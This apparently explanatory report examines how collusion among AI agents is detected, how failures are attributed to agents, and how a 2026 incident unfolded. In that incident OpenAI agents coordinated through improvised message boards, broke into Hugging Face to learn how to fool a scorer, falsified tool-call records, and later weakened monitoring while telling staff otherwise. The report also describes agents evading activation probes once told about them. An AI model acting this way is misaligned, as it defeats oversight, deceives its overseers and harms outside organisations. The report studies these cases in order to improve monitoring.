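The blackjack result is impressive because the agents invented their own signals. A Claude Sonnet model that read the conversations caught only 11 of 20 games with collusion, even when given examples of how colluding agents behave in the committee task. But the test included just 20 honest games. Zero false alarms in 20 games is compatible with a true false-positive rate as high as 14%, which would produce far too many false alarms for a firm with 10,000 purchases a month.

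No method was best in every case, and Rose and colleagues argue that none is likely to be, because the ideal test depends on how many agents collude and how strong the signs are. On the uninstructed task, neither Peak Suspicion nor Deception Split did better than chance.

*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) describes a method that needs no labelled examples of collusion. The method looks for activations that a colluding pair shares with no other agent. On the core scenarios, it kept 85% of the trained probes' advantage over chance, which would be an AUC of about 0.93 if the probes scored 1.00. It can divide four agents into the colluding pair and the other pair, but it can't tell which pair is colluding. It also requires the agents to have the same model and role.

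### Told to collude, or colluding?

In NARCBench, every colluding agent had an instruction to collude and no honest agent did. A probe could therefore reach a perfect score by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent followed it.

Mohsin and Rahman checked this by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused. The next table compares three probes on a 14-billion-parameter model: one trained by the NARCBench method, one whose training included refusers as honest agents, and one trained only on agents that could freely choose whether to join in.

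| Measure | NARCBench method | Trained with refusers | Trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, colluding agents against refusers | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, after removing the instruction from the input | – | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Attempts caught before the vote, with 1% false alarms | 6% | 86% | 19% to 45%, depending on the added examples |

The NARCBench method couldn't distinguish colluding agents from refusers. The probe trained with refusers could, but mostly by detecting the instruction and a note in the refusers' input saying they had declined. Once the researchers removed both, its AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. Part of that fall may have occurred because the new inputs differed from the probe's training data. The probe trained on free choices held up better after the same change, which suggests that activations contain some information about the agent's decision. That probe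 still missed more than half of the attempts.

Detecting an instruction can still be useful, for instance to find out which agents have read a planted command, but it doesn't justify shutting those agents down.

Mohsin and Rahman also trained a collusive goal into a model's weights, so that no input mentioned it. The probe trained with refusers separated these agents from honest ones with an AUC of 0.995, but at the old threshold it flagged 21% to 28% of the honest groups as well as every group with such agents. The free-choice probe flagged no honest groups, but it flagged only 14% of the colluding ones. Both probes' scores had shifted, so an operator would have to set new thresholds using known honest runs of the new model.

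Telling agents about the monitor also shifted its scores. When every agent knew that a monitor was reading its activations, the monitor caught 71% of attempts, down from 87%. When the colluding agents were also told to avoid detection, it caught 55%. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss, but these agents had not been trained to evade a probe, and agents with that training might evade it more successfully.

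Probes and text monitors can each fail where the other works. Mohsin and Rahman's probe had an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance, on the published conversations where counting words gave 0.89. The probe failed because the agents colluded openly and without an instruction. In the blackjack game, the probes succeeded and the text monitors mostly failed. The purchasing firm could use both methods on its own agents if it ran open models, but it can see only the messages its suppliers' sales agents send and the prices they charge.

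## After a failure, can the responsible agent be found?

Suppose the monitors raised no alarm, the firm has lost its €36,000, and it now wants to know which of its agents to fix. Attribution means finding out which agent, and which step of its work, caused an outcome. A good trace narrows the search to the records for this order, but somebody still has to work out which of them mattered.

In the laptop purchase, the supplier claimed to be approved, and the planner passed this on as fact. The checker didn't look the supplier up, and the payer sent the money as the planner had told it to. All three caused the loss, because the firm would still have its money if any of them had acted differently. But an agent is to blame only if it also failed to do the job it was given, as the planner and the checker did and the payer did not. Records and experiments can establish causes, but blame also depends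 on what the firm expected each agent to do.

### Labelling failed runs

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can identify the agent responsible for a failure. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs on questions that require web searches, files and other tools. Most came from teams that a program had assembled for each question, and 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents.

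Three experts labelled each run with the agent most responsible, the step where that agent went wrong and the reason. They looked for the decisive error, a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a run had several, they chose the earliest. When one of them was unsure about a label, all three discussed it until they agreed. They then checked each other's work. The whole process took about 84 hours.

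Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways. The table shows averages over both kinds of team, with and without the correct answer to the question.

| What the model read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| The whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time, stopping at the first mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| The whole log, then the half that contains the mistake, and so on | 40.5% | 13.6% |
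| Nothing (a random guess) | 20.6% | 11.6% |

When the model read the whole log, it could compare agents more easily, but it picked the right step less often than random guessing would. The best method for finding the step was only slightly better than guessing. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost no decisive steps.

Finding a mistake is much easier than finding the one that caused the failure. For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four annotators marked every error in 148 traces and found 841, nearly six per trace. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly identified both the location and type of an error only 11% of the time.

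People agree more closely on what kind of failure occurred. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) sorts failures into 14 types in three groups: poor specifications, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking. Its annotators reached an agreement of 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. From a label such as inadequate checking, the firm knows which part of the design to look at, but the label describes a whole run and doesn't identify a step.

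### How far the results had moved by 2026

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that found the decisive step more often on the same 184 runs than any of the ten earlier methods it was compared with. The method starts from the step where the failure became visible and works backwards through the information each step used. A model then marks where an error entered, where agents passed it on and where it was corrected. A separate search looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. Each search yields at most two candidates, and the model judges which repair would have prevented the failure.

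The next table compares this method with the best of Zhang and colleagues' three methods. Both used GPT-4o without giving it the correct answer to the question.

| Kind of team | Right agent, 2025 | Right agent, 2026 | Right step, 2025 | Right step, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembled by a program | 51% | 67% | 17% | 50% |
| Magentic-One | 53% | 74% | 9% | 33% |

Since the model is the same, the gain comes from the method, though part of it may come from fitting the method to this benchmark. Liao and colleagues' method includes rules about which agent counts as responsible, for example when one agent writes a plan and another carries it out. When they replaced GPT-4o with three newer models, step accuracy fell to about 40% for the assembled teams and to between 25% and 29% for Magentic-One.

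Better records help too. The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the runs. The paper's benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with full inputs, outputs and system settings. A model that could search these records found the right step in 30% of cases, against 17% without the inputs and settings. A firm that logs only its agents' outputs should therefore expect to trace many errors to the wrong step.

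Some published figures are much higher. Duan, Li and colleagues (*RecordRoute*, 2026) trained a small program on labelled failures, and it found the right step in 91% of the runs in Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers took successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept those that then failed. The labels are unusually reliable because the makers know what they changed. But on TraceElephant's natural failures, the *RecordRoute* method found only 27% of the steps.

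Part of this gap is due to length. The runs with inserted errors average about six records and the natural ones about 27, so the runs with inserted errors have fewer wrong answers to choose from. The inserted errors also seem to look different from ordinary steps. When Duan and colleagues masked the content words, their program still found 87% of the inserted errors, so it relied little on what the agents were talking about. A firm can't count on its own agents' mistakes being so easy to recognise.

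By late 2026, the best methods found the right agent in about two thirds to three quarters of natural failures, and the right step in about a third to a half. That is a large improvement on 2025, but their results are still too unreliable to act on without checking.

### When the experts disagree

These percentages measure agreement with human labels, and benchmarks use different labeling conventions. Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest decisive error, which in the laptop purchase is the planner's. Chen and colleagues blame the step at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it, they blame that agent, which here is the checker. A method that named the planner would therefore be marked correct only on the first benchmark.

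Even experts with the same instructions disagree. Before any discussion, Chen and colleagues' annotators had an agreement of 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 289 runs and marked every step they thought had contributed to a failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16% were marked by all three, and 56% were marked by just one. The experts often had different ideas of what the agents should have done. For instance, one might expect an agent to search the web first, while another thinks it fine to start by writing code.

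*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports far less disagreement. Three annotators labelled 486 failed runs, and at least two agreed on 98% of the runs in one set of tasks and 92% in the other. But a two-thirds majority is easier to reach than unanimity, and choosing one critical error is a narrower task than marking every contributing step. Reported disagreement therefore depends a good deal on the labelling task and on how agreement is defined.

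In and colleagues conclude that language models are better at attribution than earlier benchmarks suggested, because those benchmarks accepted a single right answer and counted other reasonable ones as wrong. They had models rank the suspect steps and scored each ranking from 0 to 1 against the experts' votes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on runs by automatically assembled teams, where a random ranking scored 0.31. The models still have trouble with long runs. On the longer Magentic-One runs, Sonnet 4.5 scored only 0.44, against 0.13 for a random ranking.

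A ranked list is probably more useful to the purchasing firm. The firm could ask models from several developers which steps may have caused the failure, then start with the steps that most of the models list. A study by In and colleagues found that combining answers from different developers' models worked better than using repeated answers from one model.

### Running the failure again

An investigator can run an experiment instead of asking for opinions. In a replay, the investigator restores the network to the moment before a suspect step, replaces that step with a correct one, and lets all the agents continue from there. If the failure disappears, the step was a cause. *CausalFlow* (2026) uses replays to search for the smallest repair that turns a failure into a success.

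In the laptop purchase, the investigator would replace the planner's message with one that says the supplier only claims to be approved. If the checker then looks the supplier up and stops the order, the original order went through because of the planner's wording.

To replay a failure, the firm needs the log, a saved copy of every agent's memory and files at the moment being replayed, the same versions of the models, and tools that can safely be run again. For example, the payer must send money to a simulated bank. Somebody also has to decide what the correct step would have been.

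Replaying a failure with one step changed can show whether that change would have prevented the loss, but it can't distinguish a mistake from a proper action that somebody else's mistake made harmful. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that reads a message with a planted command to issue a refund, decides to obey and then issues the refund. The paper calls it a mistake to blame the step that issued the refund, because that step only carried out the earlier decision. But a replay without the refund also prevents the loss. In the same way, a firm would have kept its money if the payer had refused to pay, even if paying was the proper action.

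Chance can also mislead the investigator. Language models don't write the same text every time, so the order might succeed on a second attempt even if nobody changes anything. Suppose it fails in 60% of reruns. If the investigator "corrects" a step that doesn't matter and reruns the order once, there is a 40% chance that the order succeeds and the step looks decisive. With ten such steps, each tested once, the chance that at least one looks decisive is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or more than 99%.

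The investigator therefore has to compare failure rates over many reruns, as in a substitution test, but replacing one step instead of a whole agent. If the order fails in 30 of 50 reruns with the planner's original message and in 5 of 50 with the corrected one, the correction lowers the failure rate by 50 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 16. According to *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), *Causal Agent Replay* also estimates how a change shifts the distribution of outcomes.

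*Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) points out that the computation needed for replay grows with the number of steps, the kinds of change and the number of repeats. With 60 steps, three possible changes to each and 50 repeats, one failed order would require 9,000 reruns. The paper proposes predicting which steps are worth replaying.

Chen and colleagues did something similar, but first had a model pick out the steps most likely to be at fault and replayed only from those. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, and agent accuracy barely changed. The gain may be small because a replay can't help if the step actually at fault wasn't picked. A replay also can't show which agent was responsible for catching a mistake, which Chen and colleagues' labels take into account.

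Replays can also miss real causes. Suppose the planner chose a supplier that doesn't exist and the payer also entered the wrong account number. Either error alone would have lost the money. If the investigator corrects only one, the other still loses the money, so neither looks like a cause. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction alone would make the run succeed, and no step here qualifies. The investigator would have to correct two steps at once, and a 60-step run has 1,770 pairs to try.

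### Sharing responsibility

When several agents contribute to a failure, the firm may want to know how much each contributed. A standard way to calculate this is the Shapley value, which *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) traces to a 1953 paper on cooperative games. The Shapley value was designed to divide the gains from cooperation fairly, but it can also divide a loss.

The investigator starts with a hypothetical version of the laptop purchase in which every agent acts correctly, then restores each agent's actual behaviour, one agent at a time, and notes which agent's behaviour turns success into failure. The result depends on the order, so the investigator repeats this for every possible order and averages the results.

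Suppose the purchase fails only if the planner makes an error and the checker misses it. The table leaves out the researcher because it acted correctly and doesn't affect the outcome.

| Order in which actual behaviour returns | Whose behaviour completes the failure |
|---|---|
| Planner, checker, payer | Checker |
| Planner, payer, checker | Checker |
| Checker, planner, payer | Planner |
| Checker, payer, planner | Planner |
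| Payer, planner, checker | Checker |
| Payer, checker, planner | Planner |

The planner and the checker each complete the failure in three of six orders, so each gets one half. The payer never does, so it gets nothing. In general, if *n* agents took part, agent *i*'s share is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (*n* − |S| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [v(S ∪ {*i*}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every group S of agents that doesn't include *i*, and |S| is the group's size. v(S) is the probability of failure when the agents in S behave as they did and all others behave correctly. The fraction in the first bracket is the share of orderings of the agents in which exactly those in S come before *i*.

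The Shapley value also works where replaying one correction at a time finds nothing. With the fake supplier and the wrong account number, whichever error comes first is enough to cause the failure, so the planner and the payer get one half each. But the shares alone don't show whether the firm has to fix both agents or just one. The planner and the checker also get one half each, although fixing either of them would have saved the order, while the planner and the payer both have to be fixed.

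The calculation is manageable for a small network. Four agents form 16 groups, so running each group 50 times would take 800 runs. Twenty agents form over a million groups. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that published experiments with this approach have used at most 1,000 agents, and proposes an approximation for larger populations.

### Compared with what?

The shares also depend on what the investigator counts as correct behaviour. The equal split between the planner and the checker compares the real checker with a perfect one. The investigator could just as well compare it with an ordinary checker that catches 60% of such errors, or with no checker.

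| What the investigator compares the checker with | Planner's share | Checker's share |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect checker | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A checker that catches 60% of such errors | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| No checker | 1 | 0 |

In the middle row, the planner's error causes a failure 40% of the time when only the planner's behaviour is restored, and 100% of the time when the real checker's is restored too. The planner therefore adds 0.4 if its behaviour is restored before the checker's and 1 if it is restored after, which averages 0.7. With no checker at all, the planner's error always causes a failure, so the real checker made failure no more likely than having no checker.

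The payer's share can change too. If the firm had expected the payer to look up new suppliers itself, the order would have failed only because all three agents fell short, and each agent's share would be one third. All of these comparisons are mathematically valid, but they reflect different views of what each agent's job was. The firm should write down those jobs before a failure, because otherwise whoever chooses the comparison can largely choose which agent is blamed.

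### What the firm can do with the answer

Repair needs the least certainty. If a model flags the planner's wording as the likely cause, an engineer can change the planner's instructions, rerun the order and see whether the change helps. A wrong guess wastes some time and computation. A short list of likely steps is often enough. On 126 failures from Who&When, Duan and colleagues' program ranked the right step first in 37% of cases and in the top three in 78%.

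Patterns over many failures are more reliable than single verdicts. In the Magentic-One logs, Zhang and colleagues' three methods were frequently wrong about individual runs, but the agent they blamed most often was also the one the experts blamed most often. Such patterns are reliable only if the mistakes don't all fall on the same agent. A judge that tends to blame whichever agent acted last would give an agent that usually acts last an undeserved bad record, however many failures it reviewed.

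If the firm removed whichever agent a method identified as responsible, it would remove the wrong one in about one of every three or four failures, even at the best accuracies of 2026. Even a correct verdict may not justify removal. The planner handles every order and makes the hardest decisions, so it may cause the most failures and still be better than any available replacement. Restarting an agent with the same model probably won't help either, unless the fault came from the history of the run that was shut down. The firm needs a substitution test to find out whether a different planner would do better.

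Liability, the legal duty to make good a loss, requires the most. It falls on people and organisations, and the firm is the principal of all four agents, so the division of responsibility among them makes little legal difference. That division could matter if another company had supplied the checker and promised that it would look up every supplier. A replay could then help show that the missed check led to the loss. Courts often ask a similar question, whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. They also deal with harms that have two sufficient causes. If two people light separate fires that merge and burn down a house, many courts would hold both liable, even though either fire alone would have destroyed it.

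An accuracy of 74% on a benchmark doesn't prove which agent was responsible in an individual case. To prove that, the firm would need the original records, the replays with their margins of error, and the contract that set out the checker's job. The contract or the law may divide the loss differently from the Shapley shares, so a share of one half doesn't mean that the other company owes half the money.

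### Mistake or intent?

None of these methods shows whether the planner misread the researcher's report or deliberately misrepresented it. The message, the loss and the result of a replay would be the same in both cases. The benchmarks don't help much, because they mostly contain agents that tried to answer a question or fix a program and failed. An agent that wanted to hide its part in a failure could leave misleading records, which would probably make these methods less accurate.

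The firm's next step depends on the cause. Clearer instructions may fix a misreading, but an agent that misled the checker on purpose could do so again in another way. If the planner instead obeyed a planted command, the firm would have to find the command and every other agent that read it.

The investigator can read the planner's chain of thought, but it may not reflect how the model reached its decision. The investigator can also replay the step many times, changing only what the planner has to gain or what it believes about oversight. Suppose the planner misstates the supplier's status in 30 of 100 reruns when it is told that a checker will review the order, and in 31 of 100 when it is told that nobody will. That suggests carelessness. If the numbers were 4 and 31, the firm should be more worried, although the planner might just read more carefully when it expects a review, as many honest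 employees do. The investigator could check this by counting the planner's other mistakes. A careless planner should also get quantities and delivery dates wrong more often when it expects no review. Carelessness would be a much less plausible explanation if the planner misstated only the supplier's status.

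## Which signals were seen and missed in the incidents of 2026?

The laptop purchase involved one loss and a few dozen records. In July 2026 OpenAI faced a much larger case. Agents that it had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors weren't running on these agents, but there were other signs. Agents had been leaving each other notes for two months, and OpenAI's staff had come across this activity at least twice before the attack.

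### From the first note to the attack

Agents in OpenAI's research environment could install software from Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran so that they wouldn't need the open internet. Many shared one login to it and could see text that the others left there. The agents that later attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a program through a given security flaw. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published in August.

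| Date | Signal | Who saw it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file | Other agents, from 13 May | They reply and add notes, which grow into a message board |
| About 26 May | An agent uses the board, and agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team | OpenAI doesn't state what the team did |
| 27 June | A security tool reports a port sweep, a systematic search for open connections | On-call responders, who trace it to ExploitGym agents using a message board | They advise that nobody needs to stop the test |
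| 4 July | Heavy agent traffic makes Artifactory unavailable | Responders, after an alert on 5 July | They find that agents have gained administrator access, and they rebuild the server; cyber tests resume on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents start a new board on the rebuilt server | Other agents | The attack begins on 11 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in | OpenAI, as a customer | OpenAI asks the next day whether its own data is affected |
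| 19 July | A security tool reports unusual identity-related activity | Responders | They begin stopping the tests that day and link them to Hugging Face on 20 July |

OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The port-sweep alert came two weeks before the break-in. The alert that finally worked arrived at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets belonging to OpenAI itself.

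### Twelve hundred agents and one busy coordinator

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the METR and Redwood Research report on the attack, found that about 1,200 agents used the new board between 8 and 13 July. They sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95% ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

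Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. Within hours they had found other ways to produce the right answers. But they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had reached improperly, although OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. They therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

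One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Many recipients then passed parts of their work to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 trajectories at random and found work derived from this agent in nine of them. With a sample that small, the true share could be from about 17% to 48%, or roughly 200 to 570 of the 1,200 agents.

OpenAI would have learned a great deal from this agent's trajectory, but the agent wasn't a main organiser of the attack. Other agents found the Hugging Face passwords, discovered the way in and divided up the work. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. The investigators' software classed eleven agents as the most important organisers. All eleven had stopped by early on 12 July, and activity then fell sharply. This doesn't show that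 removing the organisers would have ended the attack, because many other agents stopped at the same moment and the investigators couldn't establish why.

Several agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to test an idea for the other agents, and some crashed as a result. A monitor that read only the last few actions of one of the crashed runs might reasonably have classed it as a technical fault.

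### Recorded but unread

Most of the signs were in OpenAI's records while the agents were still running. The chain of thought was the easiest to read. One agent reasoned, "There is a shared message board", and others wrote just as openly about cheating. A per-agent monitor that read this text could have noticed that agents were in contact without comparing trajectories. The attack is therefore a poor example of harm that no single agent's record reveals. A network-level monitor would mainly have shown the scale of the activity and the routes by which work spread.

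The messages on the package server were another sign. Three hours after the first one appeared on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188. Software packages don't normally contain requests for help, so even a simple search for such text could have raised an alarm. But the search would have had to cover the whole server, because the agents wrote their notes in a different place after the rebuild.

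Counting entries might have been enough to reveal the unusual activity. By 20 July, the area of the server that contained the board held about 20 million entries, of which only 1.2 million belonged to messages and shared files. From a first inspection of the rest, Wijk and colleagues judged that less than 5% came from ordinary use. On that rough estimate, the total was about twenty times what legitimate work would have produced. OpenAI had a recent reason to watch for heavy traffic, because it had shut down the server on 4 July.

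On 11 July hundreds of agents with different tasks turned to the same outside company, Hugging Face. This could have happened without coordination, because Hugging Face is an obvious place to search for test data and copies of one model are likely to think of it independently. A leaked password that appears in many supposedly isolated trajectories would be stronger evidence of coordination, unless each agent had found it at the same public source.

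OpenAI could have used the tasks to decide where to look. It found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Each of them was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a task that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning.

Unsolved tasks would have been an easy way to choose which runs to read, though an unsolved task isn't evidence of misconduct. Suppose OpenAI had started 20,000 agents, spread evenly over the tasks, and that the agents on the board were divided between solved and unsolved tasks in the same way as the tasks they discussed. About 4,400 agents would have had unsolved tasks, and about a quarter of those would have been on the board, compared with 6% of all agents. The risk was also partly known, because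 ExploitGym's developers estimated, according to Wijk and colleagues, that 30% to 40% of the target programs couldn't be broken into through the intended flaw. That is more than the share of tasks OpenAI's models never solved, so models may have passed some impossible tasks by other routes. A correct answer to an impossible task would therefore also be a reason to read the transcript.

The signals missed in May also mattered because the agents were in training. The research model behind most of the attack was being trained during the weeks when the first board existed, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels. OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning from one of the training runs and found that the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, had risen sharply. The overall rate of unauthorised communication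 had stayed roughly constant, so a monitor that only counted unauthorised messages would have missed the rise.

### Read but not acted on

The failure on 27 June is the most instructive because the responders understood much of what they saw. They had correctly traced an alert to agents that were using a package server as a message board. A port sweep is ambiguous in a cybersecurity test, where agents are supposed to hack, but notes passed between separate runs were much less ambiguous because the test gave agents no reason to send them.

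Eight days later, responders investigating the outage found far more serious evidence. This time they took the server offline, removed the shared login from new work and reported the flaw to the software's developer. But the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand what the communication meant. The June responders' findings hadn't reached the people who needed them in July. The repair closed the path the agents had used but didn't stop them from looking for one another, and they had a new board within three days of the rebuild.

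OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the attack primarily as a security issue, and only later as the result of models resorting to misaligned strategies. A security team asks which flaw let an intruder in, and it can close the case once that flaw is fixed. If the intruder is a model under test, somebody also has to ask why it tried to break in and whether its copies will try again.

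On 25 May, OpenAI also discovered that a model had used an exposed access key without permission while answering a routine question, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, which lists misconduct that OpenAI has since disclosed. Seven weeks later, agents used exposed passwords to enter Hugging Face. The May case alone wouldn't have been enough to predict a coordinated attack, but together with the message board it would have shown that agents could both find credentials and tell each other about them.

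It remains unclear why the responders let the test continue in June. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its models' reasoning in their own words and none of its employees' reasoning. The lack of employee reasoning matters more here, because the responders may have thought the sandbox would hold, or they may have lacked the authority to stop an expensive run, and those problems need different remedies.

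### Not recorded, or altered

The gaps in recording were small compared with the records that went unread. About a tenth of the activity was missing from the transcripts, and some messages travelled through other websites, though the investigators believe these were a small minority. Wijk and colleagues tried to trace 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them by looking for the matching actions in the transcripts. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

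Some agents also altered records of their own actions, though the two accounts of this differ. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts. All of these were small, obvious tests, but the investigators can't rule out subtler falsifications. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive.

Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different log from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators. But Wijk and colleagues guess that a scoring model would have used transcripts like theirs, and they hadn't seen OpenAI's report before they published. OpenAI could settle the question by naming the log its monitors read and comparing it with the 96 transcripts.

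The agents said they wanted to deceive the automated scorer rather than people, and they showed little interest in changing their chain of thought. The transcript also showed steps they took to set up the false output. So a monitor that could see their reasoning would probably still have had enough evidence to detect the deception, if it read the run from the beginning.

### What outsiders haven't checked

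OpenAI set the investigation's period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The investigators saw one transcript from 26 June, which confirms that agents were already using a message board. OpenAI is the only source for the rest of the account of May and June, for the staff's decisions and for the July alerts. The investigators had also agreed not to examine whether the safeguards were effective or how well OpenAI had responded.

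OpenAI selected the data by searching for traces of the main board, and it could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the removals marked in the text. They took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models. They couldn't question the research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

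A more serious weakness is that the investigators couldn't read most of the material. They relied on AI assistants running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The assistants wrote over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that people took some time to notice. For example, an agent in the attack used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a Hugging Face program under a harmless-sounding description, and an assistant's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators saw no deliberate lies but aren't confident they would have detected them.

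These limits affect some findings more than others. The message count is fairly reliable because it comes from the server's own entries. Estimates of what agents intended, or of the share of assignments that one agent gave, depend more on an AI model's judgement.

There is even less evidence from other companies. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, and they point to a UK AI Security Institute report on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing, so the problem is probably not limited to OpenAI's server or its models.

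### Would the new monitor have raised the alarm in time?

OpenAI has since extended chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and testing of its frontier models. It claims that its current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running in July. The first confirmed disclosure of data from Hugging Face's servers came at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so the page would have arrived by early on 10 July. By then the new board had existed for about a day and a half.

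The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. OpenAI also tried another safeguard on some of the July runs, a model that reviews risky tool calls before an agent carries them out. In preliminary tests, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

But this is OpenAI's retrospective claim about its own product. The company had studied the attack for weeks and says that hindsight improved its ability to find such behaviour. It gives no false-positive rate, which matters a great deal because every honest agent in this test also reasons about breaking into software. Suppose a monitor watching the same 20,000 agents catches 80% of those on the board and wrongly flags 1% of the others. With 53 agents on the board, as there were after three hours, it would raise about 42 correct alarms and 200 false ones. With 1,200 on the board, about 84%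 of its alarms would be correct, but stopping the agents would do less good by then.

The July runs were also unusual because OpenAI had switched off its cybersecurity filters to measure what the models could do, and the agents ran without the instructions and review systems that its customers' agents get. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, production software and instructions cut the agents' tendency to attack outside infrastructure by more than 99%. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how often customers' agents would launch such attacks, but better evidence about what happens when a company removes the usual safeguards for a test without replacing them with a monitor.

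A page would also have helped only if somebody had then stopped the runs, and in June people had read an alert and decided not to. OpenAI's new procedures address this more directly than the monitor does. They will make unauthorised coordination between agents or runs a reason to escalate in its own right. For the most severe alerts, the teams that receive the page must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Had that rule applied on 27 June, it would probably have stopped the test, since the alarm was real. But each false alarm can also interrupt a large run, and staff may come under pressure to clear alarms quickly.

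### The first real test

An incident on 20 September tested these changes on a live run. An agent in training, which was trying to identify the writer of a blog post, got around the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report on OpenAI's findings, the monitor detected the contact after about 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the run only after about two and a half hours.

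The fast detection supports the claim that monitoring would have helped in July. The response took far longer than the 30 minutes in OpenAI's plan, and OpenAI has revised its procedures again. The case also involved a single agent reaching a single service, so it gives little evidence of how the system would handle hundreds of agents at once.

When OpenAI looked for similar cases, it found some whose severity the monitor had underestimated. In others, the agent hadn't obtained the information it wanted, and this was wrongly taken as a sign that it hadn't reached the outside service. An agent can reach a service without getting what it wants from it. OpenAI responded by adding two independent blocks, either of which should be enough to prevent this kind of access, and by suspending training of its most advanced models.

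### What the wider review found

OpenAI is now reviewing its old records and keeps finding things that nobody read at the time. On 18 June, while the first message board was in use, an agent researching public spending on medicines got into an Australian health-services portal without permission. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, 54 days later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, Mediafax reports. The Australian authorities said the agent had not accessed personal data.

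MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reported that OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations of such activity by 25 September. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) reported that the number had passed 100 a week later. It will probably rise further, since OpenAI expects the review to take months. These figures don't measure the harm done, which ranges from bypassed access controls to unwanted posts.

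Agents left messages on public wiki pages, among other places. Techzine reports that OpenAI had limited these agents to requests that normally only read a page, but some older sites also accept new text through such requests. A log that classed every such request as a read would have recorded the contact but not shown that the agent had left a message. Techzine also reports that OpenAI now uses 20% of its computing power for training and evaluation on monitoring.

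OpenAI is also rewriting its main safety document and has promised to publish reports of misconduct before it has fully fixed the cause, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). That should help other developers search their own logs for the same behaviour.

More monitoring also gives agents more opportunities to interfere with it. The Geek's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI дважды отключили системы контроля в октябре*, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI's agents weakened monitoring systems twice in October and that one told staff the opposite. A planted case, like the purchasing firm's weekly forged invoice, would expose such a failure without relying on the agent's word.

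## What can be seen when the agents belong to different organisations?

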